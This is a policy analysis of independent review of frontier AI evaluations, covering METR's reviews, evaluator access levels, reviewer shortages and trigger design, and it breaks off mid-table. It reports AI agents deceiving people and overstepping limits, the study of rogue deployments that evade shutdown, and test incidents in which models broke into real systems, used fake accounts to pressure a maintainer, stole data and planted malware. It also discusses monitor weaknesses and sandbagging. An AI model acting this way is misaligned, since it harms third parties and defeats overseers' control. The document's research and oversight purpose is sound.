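In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim warns against both trusting AI evaluations and ignoring them. He argues that even a bad evaluation gives some information if readers know what the evaluators did, what the result implies and what should be done about it. EY's finding on YouTube failed the first condition, because readers could not tell how EY had checked the platform's accuracy.

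The British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, took a similar position in 2024. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify with confidence that a system is safe, but still considered outside testing critical. Outsiders could check companies' claims, help companies improve their safeguards, develop better methods and prepare governments for new dangers. State bodies could also draw on national security expertise that companies lack.

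The AI Security Institute has remained cautious. The UK government introduced a later survey of the institute's results in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describing them as findings from controlled tests and not an assessment of real-world risks. In July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute also published a post that month on international best practice and open questions in AI measurement.

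Testing can be useful before certification is possible, as it was when the institute's results supported OpenAI's highest cyber rating for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Reviewers can also examine the tests themselves. Gasser and colleagues propose periodic independent checks of whether a test still tracks the danger it was designed for, and an expiry date for any test that nobody has revalidated. They list several warning signs:

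- Models suddenly reach the top of a test's scale.
- The leading models' scores bunch together.
- Scores rise without a matching change in real-world performance.
- Test questions turn up in a model's training data.

A reviewer can look for all of these without a better test. This check might have caught Hubble's faulty instruments, and it does not require the reviewer to vouch for the result.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case on automated research

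Anthropic's case on automated research depended mainly on the staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. METR's review of that case shows how outside review of an unmeasured risk works in practice.

According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the survey questions, details of how it followed up with participants, some results of its monitoring for faster research, and an internal review of the report. METR also had material from an earlier review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

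METR asked whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported each major claim and whether METR itself agreed. Its updated review reached these verdicts:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
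| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |

The survey had a basic flaw, which could be seen in its questions, but these were not public. The most reassuring answer employees could give was that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the survey defined "unlikely" as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 45%, Anthropic would have recorded the same result as if they had all put it at 1%.

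The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the higher risk level applied. The key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic contacted only the five employees whose initial answers were less reassuring, to clarify what they meant. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

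METR also found gaps that a better survey would not have filled. Anthropic had considered whether AI could automate research completely, but progress could also accelerate dramatically if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing the fields.

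METR could make all these criticisms without measuring the risk. But to agree that the risk was very low, it needed evidence from outside the report, including months of public use of Opus 4.6.

A reviewer working before the release could not have drawn on those months of public use. METR began its official review on 6 March 2026 and finished it on 27 April, long after Anthropic had released the model. Without outside evidence, METR would probably have asked for much more information. If Anthropic had not supplied enough, METR would have rated some of the problems as critical.

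#### What changed between the two versions

METR finished two versions of the review, one of the report as Anthropic had published it and one that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The updated version leaves out two criticisms:

- Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. In fact, 15 gave that answer, some only after the follow-up, and one never answered the question directly. METR rated this a significant issue.
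- The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, but Anthropic's report left out that word, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. METR rated this a minor issue.

METR (2026) recommended that readers use the original version. The corrections would make Anthropic's report more accurate but would not make the survey better evidence, and METR still found the case inadequate. For future surveys, it recommended more participants, neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%".

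The review could still falsely reassure someone who read only its last line. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, and a company or journalist could truthfully quote that without mentioning that METR found the evidence inadequate.

### METR's study of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report went further and built its own case. It assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

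METR had access to each company's most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with that company on which non-public information could be disclosed. It then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

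METR organised the evidence as a detective might, by means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found:

- **Means:** Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating opponents.
- **Motive:** Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete hard tasks, or to appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.
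- **Opportunity:** The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring and found weaknesses, but concluded that current models would find them very hard to exploit.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

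Several kinds of evidence supported this conclusion, though no validated test could have produced it. METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, records of real incidents and information about how the models work. It gave little weight to tests of models' tendencies and to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. METR made the conclusion specific enough to be useful by stating the period it covers and what the agents could not do.

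The evidence is less varied than it looks if one fault could affect several parts of it. A model unusually good at concealment, for example, might both leave few incidents on record and perform poorly on tests of stealth. "Plausibly" also covers a wide range of probabilities, and METR gave no figure.

METR warned that the pilot was not designed for robust accountability. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether another company took part and left. Companies could remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR noted such omissions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had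 influenced these choices.

### How deeper access changes what a reviewer can find

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | What the evaluator can find |
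|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions, read answers and reasoning, and test versions with fewer safeguards | Basic facts about training data, the developer's tests and safeguards; at least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses and some dangerous abilities |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also train the model further and see how likely it considers each possible next word | Also the developer's testing methods and settings; at least 20 business days | A better estimate of the most the model can do, and weaknesses that questions alone miss |
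| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and change the model's internal activity | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data; more than 20 business days | Hidden abilities, signs of deliberate underperformance and misleading test reports |

Evaluators can measure the likelihood of a rare answer more easily at the second level than at the first. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator at AL1 who asked the question 1,000 times would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the answer (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). An evaluator at AL2 could calculate how likely that answer was from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

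AL2 mainly helps with poor elicitation, because evaluators can train the model on the task and see whether its performance jumps. AL3 can help reveal whether the model held back, because evaluators can look inside it for signs of deception. Neither level lets evaluators tell how much a given score matters in the real world.

Many outside tests have not reached even AL1. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had at most about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried testing a closed model with white-box access. Goodfire has since agreed to analyse the internal activity of OpenAI's models.

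Evaluators with deeper access could leak trade secrets or ways around safeguards, and staff have to spend time helping them. The paper argues that developers can probably control these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. It describes AL2 as "clearly within reach" for frontier companies already. The levels are tentative because they are based on public information about what companies have allowed.

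The levels also focus on evaluating a model, which is only part of assessing a company. In its four-company study, METR seems to have had mostly black-box access to the models, since it used them and read their reasoning. Much of what it learned came from how the companies used and monitored their agents. In the Anthropic review, the most revealing document was a questionnaire. For a risk with no valid test, a reviewer may learn more from a company's records than from a closer look at the model.

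### Which claims a reviewer can support

Without a validated method, a reviewer can support claims about the evidence and about what people have observed. But if weak tests fail to find a danger, that does not show the danger is absent.

| Claim | Can a reviewer support it? |
|---|---|
| The developer has described its evidence accurately | Yes, by comparing the report with the original records |
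| The evidence does not justify the conclusion | Yes, by identifying a gap in the reasoning |
| A safeguard was switched on and worked as the developer described | Yes, by checking records and testing it |
| The model can do at least this much | Yes, if it succeeded without cheating |
| The model could not have caused a specific kind of harm during a specific period | Sometimes, with deep access and several kinds of evidence |
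| The model lacks a dangerous ability | No, because a better test might find it |
| The chance of a catastrophe is below a stated figure | No, because nobody knows how often the methods are wrong |

Checking safeguards can be especially valuable because it often requires no estimate of the danger. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for misuse. The company then revised its past assessment of some chemical and biological risks. A reviewer with access to the right records could look for such a gap without knowing how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

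In the same report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before, because its best tests had become too easy for its models. A reviewer could confirm that the tests were too easy and that Anthropic had become less certain. But the reviewer, like Anthropic, would still have to use judgement to decide whether "low" was the right rating.

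## Are there enough qualified reviewers?

There are enough qualified reviewers for a few detailed studies a year, but probably not for a rule that sends every severe risk in every frontier model to independent review. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had 35 employees in August 2026 and could raise money faster than it could find people to hire. The EU had a similar shortage when it required stricter outside assessment of medical devices before it had enough assessors, and it had to give manufacturers more than three extra years to comply.

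### Who could do the reviews

A few small organisations and government institutes do most of the outside work on frontier models, and each covers only some of the risks.

| Reviewer | Main field | Recent work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Automated research, loss of control and companies' monitoring | Six people inside Anthropic; a study of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Apollo Research | Whether models undermine their own alignment or the controls on them | Six people inside OpenAI for four months |
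| Transluce | Whether a company's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A six-week pilot at OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Analysis for OpenAI |
| SecureBio | Biology | Work with Anthropic; an assessment of GPT-5.5's virology skills |
| Irregular | Cyberattack | Tests of models from OpenAI and other developers |
| AI Security Institute | Cyberattack, chemistry, biology and safeguards | Tests for the UK government |

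These specialists cannot easily stand in for one another. Someone who studies deception in AI agents may be unable to judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work. Harmful manipulation has especially little coverage, because Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests detect manipulative behaviour, which is a different question from whether a model could sway a large population.

The pool of reviewers is growing. In its October announcement, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as another evaluator and said it was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. But many people with the right experience work for AI developers or hold equity in them, so they might not meet Anthropic's independence requirements.

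Governments also have trouble recruiting such people. In April 2026, the Commerce Department reportedly chose a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US counterpart of the AI Security Institute, then changed its mind during his onboarding, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

#### METR's workload

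METR's updates page lists eight reviews and evaluations of AI companies and their models between March and November 2026. METR's four-company study and its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating bring the total to at least ten. Seven of these covered only Anthropic, and two only OpenAI. Google and Meta appeared only in the four-company study.

Only two of the ten, those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, evaluated a new model before its release. The rest examined companies' written arguments, their monitoring of AI agents or the pace of their research.

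METR's commitments now overlap. The six employees it has at Anthropic make up about a sixth of its August headcount. It has also agreed to study a training run at OpenAI, and it tentatively planned to repeat the four-company study in late 2026.

### How much work a rule would create

OpenAI and Anthropic alone introduced at least nine frontier models in 2026: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 from Anthropic. If a rule required a separate review of each model for each of four risks (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, automated research, and loss of control), the two companies would have needed at least 36 reviews.

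The number of staff needed for 36 reviews depends on how thorough each one is. Three pieces of recent work give a rough range, assuming everyone involved worked full time and moved straight from one review to the next.

| Example | Effort | Full-time staff needed for 36 such reviews a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of part of Anthropic's monitoring | 1 person for 3 weeks | About 2 |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed | About 2.5 people for 11 weeks | About 19 |
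| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | 6 people for 4 months | About 72 |

The lowest figure is too low because METR's tester examined only some of the company's systems and did not assess a whole risk. The highest is probably too high, because Apollo Research will follow models through training, evaluation and internal use, and much of what it learns about OpenAI's procedures should apply to the next model.

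The middle figure of 19 people looks manageable for a field of this size, but it would rise to about 48 if Google, Meta and xAI each released models as often as OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's 35 employees include people who do other work, and the reviewers would have to cover the right specialties. Releases also come in clusters, so reviewers would be overloaded in some months and idle in others.

Reviewing whole companies instead of single models would require fewer repeat reviews. A six-person team for each of the four risks at each of five companies would come to 120 people. That is still several times METR's size, but it would not grow every time a company released a minor update.

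#### Short tests and late reviews

Developers have often limited what outside reviewers can do by giving them little time. Apollo Research wrote in September 2026 that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. For example, Apollo and the AI Security Institute had about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days in the EU code.

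When reviewers find a flaw, someone must also check the repair, and a launch schedule may leave no time for that. The AI Security Institute's experts got around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that outside testers working for the company had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked all verified serious attacks. But the institute could not verify the final version. Transformer argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

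Longer reviews can come too late. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report on 20 October and 5 November. By then it had evaluated a newer model, Opus 5.5. METR's comments could improve the next report, but they came too late to influence the decisions the August report defended.

### How a shortage of assessors delayed Europe's medical device rules

The EU tightened its medical device rules in 2017, partly in response to the PIP breast implant fraud. The new Medical Device Regulation set stricter requirements for notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices, and required them to apply for designation again. Manufacturers had to replace certificates issued under the older rules, most of them by May 2024. The law therefore increased demand for assessors while making it harder to qualify as one.

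By late 2022, EU countries had designated only 36 notified bodies under the regulation. These bodies told the European Commission that they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. More than 20,000 older certificates were due to expire by the deadline, but at the current rate the notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then. A survey that year by MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association, found that certification took 13 to 18 months on average.

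Hospitals risked losing devices that doctors still needed. In March 2023 the EU moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the others. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by that September. Devices approved under the older rules could stay on sale in the meantime, as long as they posed no unacceptable risk and their design did not change significantly.

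The legal duty attracted more assessors, and the number of notified bodies had reached about 50 by early 2025. But the growth took years, and meanwhile patients kept using devices that nobody had examined under the stricter rules.

AI reviewers would start from a weaker position than Europe's medical device certifiers, who fell behind even though they already had trained staff and established test methods. An AI law would have to create much of the profession from scratch. But there are far fewer frontier AI companies to review, so a few dozen additional experts could make a large difference, while device assessors had thousands of applications to process.

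### Whether access or people are scarcer

AI developers and evaluators have disagreed about why independent reviews are rare. In a 2024 online discussion, a commenter writing for Anthropic said they knew of no third party that could carry out a strong audit of the company, and argued that a full audit was not yet a real option. Anthropic had promised to seek comments from outside experts and to fund new evaluators.

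Another participant objected that METR had wanted to try auditing but lacked sufficient access and was working under a confidentiality agreement. A commenter writing for METR then acknowledged that the organisation was short of capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations of every leading company at short notice, but considered the companies' reluctance to give access and share information the bigger obstacle. METR could have done some useful things with little work, such as criticising a draft safety policy, checking a company's testing against a list of good practices, or placing one employee inside a company to observe.

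Events have partly supported METR's side. METR has since done two of those three things: it has reviewed Anthropic's safety reports in detail and placed its own staff inside the company. The reviewers existed, but they needed Anthropic's permission to do this work. METR also thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which took part in the four-company study, for giving it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluators had received.

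As access improved, the shortage of people became more visible. METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed and that talent was now the main constraint. She wanted a team many times larger. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports her remarks and adds that METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000.

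The organisation's finances support her account. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That would pay about 140 people its top advertised salary for a year, before computing and other costs. METR had a quarter as many staff.

Access is still a problem, though. OpenAI's November pilot provided less access than Sam Altman had promised on 12 September. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention that promise and instead presented the pilot as a way to meet the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a weaker pledge by companies to work with independent evaluators.

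The answer therefore differs between companies. A company that refuses access cannot blame its lack of review on a shortage of reviewers. At Anthropic, where six outsiders already have broad access, additional staff would probably help more than additional permissions. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said of the Anthropic arrangement that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

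If the law required developers to submit to independent review, they could no longer refuse reviewers access. But the requirement would not immediately increase the number of qualified reviewers, and every developer would need them at once, instead of only the few that now volunteer.

### When outside tests reach real systems

More outside testing also means more places where an accident could happen. In the summer of 2026, several tests of models' hacking ability reached real computer systems. OpenAI (2026) described two cases involving its models and outside testers.

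The AI Security Institute connected its test to the internet so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. It told them which simulated networks they could attack, but did not specify how they were allowed to use the internet. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services without permission. The other 17 involved another developer's models. The institute has since reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute knew of no resulting harm.

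The test began on 25 July. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI learned of it on 3 August.

Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but it had mistakenly configured the test environment to allow it. The invented name of a target happened to match a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into that site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular knew of no effects beyond the site's data. It also told OpenAI about related incidents in the same environment that involved other developers' models.

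Anthropic found a similar problem when it searched its old records after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Months earlier, its models had entered the systems of three outside companies after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) report that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and that nobody noticed at the time.

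These incidents are a good reason to control dangerous tests more tightly, but a weaker reason to leave the tests to developers, because the break-in at Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI itself ran. The institute, an outsider, found its problem within days, while Anthropic took months to find the incidents involving its own models.

#### What testers changed

The AI Security Institute stopped the affected tests and isolated the machines. Irregular paused its evaluations, added safeguards to the environment and began writing guidance on how to run such tests safely. In August, OpenAI promised to review its own approach to outside testing, including:

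- how it identifies high-risk tests and agrees on their limits
- when testers may use the internet or turn off a model's safeguards
- how they isolate the test, protect passwords and monitor the model
- when they must stop, and how quickly they must report an incident

These were plans for a review, not yet binding rules. OpenAI also said it would bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to agree on common practices.

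Evaluators are targets for human attackers as well. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for publicly available models and later probed its computer systems. METR believed they had obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator with access to unreleased models and companies' internal records would be a much more valuable target.

Good security costs money and needs specialists, which makes it harder for new evaluators to enter the field. One response is for evaluators to work on the developer's premises. OpenAI includes a secure on-site environment in its protocols for the November pilot, and METR's team works in Anthropic's offices. A small evaluator does not then need to build its own secure facility, but the developer controls the room, the computers and the entry pass.

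### Ways to find more reviewers

Governments could pay for reviews directly or charge developers a levy. Either would separate a reviewer's income from the company under review, as the common fund in Gujarat did. A hundred reviewers on METR's top salary would cost about $50 million a year, only 1% of the $5 billion that Amazon agreed to invest in Anthropic in April 2026. But METR's experience suggests that more money would not quickly bring in many more reviewers, and a levy could mainly raise the pay of existing ones.

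Organisations can also share staff. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several new ones. Two people were enough for useful work on a narrow question. Borrowing staff from a rival developer would bring in more expertise, but they would see a competitor's secrets and might return to a company with a stake in the result. OpenAI's protocols for its pilot include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which reduce this risk but also prevent some qualified people from reviewing for a time.

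Accreditation would help customers and regulators recognise a competent reviewer. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* draws on interviews with people who assess AI products for businesses. Shea Brown, who heads the assurance firm BABL AI, would build accreditation first because clients cannot tell which firms can do the work. Large companies tend to turn to one of a few familiar firms.

It is hard to decide what an accreditor should test. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in the same article that experts need "something to assess them against", and that she has to work out with every client what a good result would be. If no valid test exists for a risk, an accreditor cannot check a reviewer's answers against the truth. It could still check security, conflicts of interest and technical knowledge. It could also give candidates a developer's safety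 report with deliberate errors and see how many they find, since METR's work shows that reviewers can find such errors without measuring the risk.

Reviewers also face an unresolved legal risk. If a model passes review and later causes harm, courts might hold the reviewer, the developer or both responsible. Fathom argues that this open-ended liability discourages people from entering the field, and that insurers have little basis for covering reviewers. The legal risk would be greatest when reviewers assess the dangers they understand least. A law could limit their liability to careless or dishonest work.

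#### Whether a duty would create reviewers or a queue

Freedman and Hadfield expect demand to solve most of the problem. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress that would license independent verification organisations to judge whether developers keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. They think the talent already exists at METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, security companies and large audit firms, and that what is missing is "a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation". Freedman is the chief executive of Fathom, which promotes this approach.

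They are probably right that a legal duty would attract people and companies. Few accountants or engineers will spend years learning to assess frontier models while developers can cancel the work at any time. But the claim that talent is not what is missing is hard to reconcile with Barnes's inability to fill well-paid jobs. Audit firms have many employees who know how to check records and stay independent, but few who know how an AI model might hide its abilities. Fathom itself describes this divide and says neither the auditors nor the AI specialists can do the job alone.

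Experience with medical devices suggests that mandatory review does increase the number of reviewers, but only after a backlog has formed, so the notice period matters. The Illinois law gives auditors about eighteen months to prepare for the first audits. It covers only large developers, so initial demand should be small.

A duty that applied immediately to every unmeasured risk would give reviewers no such time. Lawmakers would then face pressure to postpone the duty, as the EU did with medical devices, or to let developers proceed when they cannot find a reviewer, as the EU code already does.

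## How could an automatic trigger be designed, and how could it fail?

Independent review prevents harm only if the reviewer catches dangerous models that the developer missed. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

Suppose that out of 1,000 new models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The developer misses 40% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. A reviewer makes errors at the same rates, and either of them can block a release.

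| Arrangement | Dangerous models released | Share of all models | Safe models blocked | Share of safe models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides alone | 20 | 2.0% | 95 | 10% |
| Review with independent errors | 8 | 0.8% | about 181 | 19% |
| Review that relies on the same flawed test | 20 | 2.0% | 95 | 10% |

If the errors are independent, the reviewer stops 12 more dangerous models but also blocks about 86 more safe ones, roughly seven for each extra dangerous model it stops.

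### When review is worth its cost

The trade-off depends on these quantities:

- p is the share of models that are dangerous.
- m is the developer's miss rate.
- c is the chance that the reviewer also misses a dangerous model that the developer missed.
- f is the developer's rate of wrongly flagging safe models.
- g is the chance that the reviewer wrongly flags a safe model that the developer passed.
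- H is the expected net harm from releasing a dangerous model.
- B is the cost of blocking a safe model.
- C is the cost of the review itself.

Review is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the benefits it blocks plus its own cost:

p × m × (1 − c) × H > (1 − p) × (1 − f) × g × B + C

With the numbers above and independent errors, this becomes 0.012H > 0.0855B + C. If blocking a safe model costs $100 million and a review costs $1 million, H must exceed about $800 million. H is an average over everything that might follow a release, so if a dangerous model had only a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the disaster would have to cost about $80 billion.

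If dangerous models were ten times rarer, H would have to be about 75 times B instead of seven times, even before counting the cost of the review. If the reviewer misses everything the developer misses, the left side is zero and the review is a waste of money.

Nobody knows p, m or c for a risk that has no validated test, so a regulator cannot fill in the formula. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) describes a similar problem in EU law, where the burden of a required evaluation must not clearly outweigh its benefit, but regulators have no established way to tell whether it does. The formula is still useful for designing a rule because it shows that the rule should target severe risks, produce few false alarms and use a reviewer whose errors differ from the developer's.

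In practice, the errors would probably partly overlap. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies a model from reliability engineering in which some misses have a cause that both parties share. If half of each party's misses had a shared cause, both would miss 25% of dangerous models, and 1.25% of all models would be dangerous and undetected. Adding more reviewers with the same weakness could never bring that share below 1.0%, whereas a single reviewer with independent errors would bring it down to 0.8%. According to the paper, even reviewers who share nothing may miss the same hard cases.

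AI tools could make the overlap worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so reviewers who use one company's model to grade another's may be less independent than they seem. A review rule should therefore require at least one method that the developer did not use.

### Who declares a method validated

The trigger stops applying to a risk once someone declares a method validated, so that person or body effectively controls it.

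- A developer knows its models best, but it would be deciding whether its own product needs a review.
- A standards body can publish a list that anyone can check. It may take years, and companies affected by the standard often help to write it.
- A regulator has legal authority and is publicly accountable, but it may lack expertise or give in to political pressure.
- A scientific panel has the expertise, though in a field this small many of its members could have ties to developers.

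*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that research institutes test reviewers' methods and standards bodies set minimum requirements. Reviewers would justify the methods they choose, and the body that licenses reviewers would judge whether the justification is good enough. The paper argues that reviewers cannot credibly certify their own methods. Under an automatic trigger, they would also have a financial reason to find every method inadequate, because they would lose work once a test was validated.

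In toxicology, for example, a committee of US agencies known as ICCVAM evaluates new tests for harmful chemicals. It judges each test's usefulness and limits for a specific purpose, with independent peer review. Its 1997 report, *Validation and Regulatory Acceptance of Toxicological Test Methods*, set conditions for calling a method validated: all supporting data should be open to review, detailed protocols should be public, and independent scientists should have examined the method and results.

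An AI panel could not copy the rule on public protocols exactly, because developers could train a model on published test questions, and some questions about biological weapons would be dangerous to publish. Panel members would need confidential access to such material. They would also need time and funding. Even toxicologists are still revising their international guidance on validation, and ICCVAM expects the new version to go for approval in 2027. A related workshop called for more public funding, particularly for independent peer review.

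#### What evidence the panel should ask for

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) contains a grading scheme that a panel could adapt. A study earns the top grade for construct validity if it defines the behaviour precisely, measures more than its surface features and distinguishes it from similar behaviour. For example, a test of strategic deception should not count sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as deception. The study should also rule out explanations such as memorisation, and its results should agree with related measures where these exist. Even the top grade supports only "moderate confidence", so it would not be enough to end independent review.

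The evidence must also match how people will use the model. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites a study in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. The models did well alone, but people using them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people using their usual resources. Similarly, a test of a model's biology knowledge could give a wrong idea of what a novice would achieve with its help. The paper also warns against testing a method on two random halves of the same data, because both halves can contain the same flaw.

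A panel could combine these requirements with the need for a known error rate:

- The method defines the risk precisely and rules out other explanations for a result.
- It reliably detects the ability in models known to have it, and rarely flags models known to lack it.
- A separate team gets consistent results.
- Evidence connects the results to real outcomes for the relevant users and tools.
- Independent scientists have examined the full data, and the approval has an expiry date.

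The second condition is hard to meet. Researchers could train models to have a harmless stand-in for the dangerous ability and see whether the test finds it. If the test found it in 29 out of 29 such models, the panel could be 95% confident that the test misses fewer than 10% of models like them. The panel would be much less sure that the test would work on a future model that had learned to hide its ability.

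### Whether severity must also be high

A trigger that ignored severity would waste reviewers' time, because many minor risks also lack validated tests. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to consider how severe and reversible a harm could be, how many people it could affect and how much the system does on its own. In their example, a model might need independent evaluation when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. The FDA similarly considers both missing information and possible harm under its De Novo rules.

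Severity can be as uncertain as the test results, so the condition should depend on the worst plausible outcome. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic floated a draft bill under which the US government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to be of a harm that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers can apply those figures to a scenario without testing any model. But a poor evaluation would seldom find an imminent risk, so the government would rarely act on the least understood dangers.

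Kalkar and colleagues also object that a focus on catastrophe neglects more common harms. A law could require cheaper reviews for those harms and reserve the most demanding reviews for risks that could kill many people.

### Whether the reviewer advises or can block

The illustration assumed that a reviewer could block a release. If the reviewer could only advise, and the developer acted on half of the warnings, the share of undetected dangers would fall from 2.0% to 1.4%, rather than to 0.8%. The share of safe models wrongly blocked would rise from 10% to 14.5%, rather than to 19%. Advice therefore prevents less harm than a binding decision, but its mistakes also do less damage.

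If a reviewer can block releases, the law must specify what happens when the reviewer cannot tell whether the model is dangerous. That outcome could be the most common one for risks without a validated test. Kalkar and colleagues would accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company could not pass by withholding records. They describe reviewers' findings as "evidence, not verdicts" and leave the consequences to regulators, courts and others.

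The forum post *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation organisations get the burden of proof backwards, because they let companies continue until someone demonstrates a danger. This is a fair criticism of a rule that permits release after a finding of insufficient evidence. But if the developer instead had to prove that a dangerous ability was absent, it could release nothing until science made such a proof possible, however small the risk turned out to be.

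One compromise would be to pause the release for a fixed period while the reviewer works. A regulator would then allow the release, allow it with conditions, or extend the pause, and would publish its reasons. The law should also specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline, for example that the developer may release the model to a limited group of users. Otherwise a slow regulator could block a model without making a decision.

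### How deep the review should go

Brundage and colleagues describe four assurance levels for auditing AI companies. The cost and readiness estimates date from January 2026 and are rough.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they can detect | Estimated cost | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
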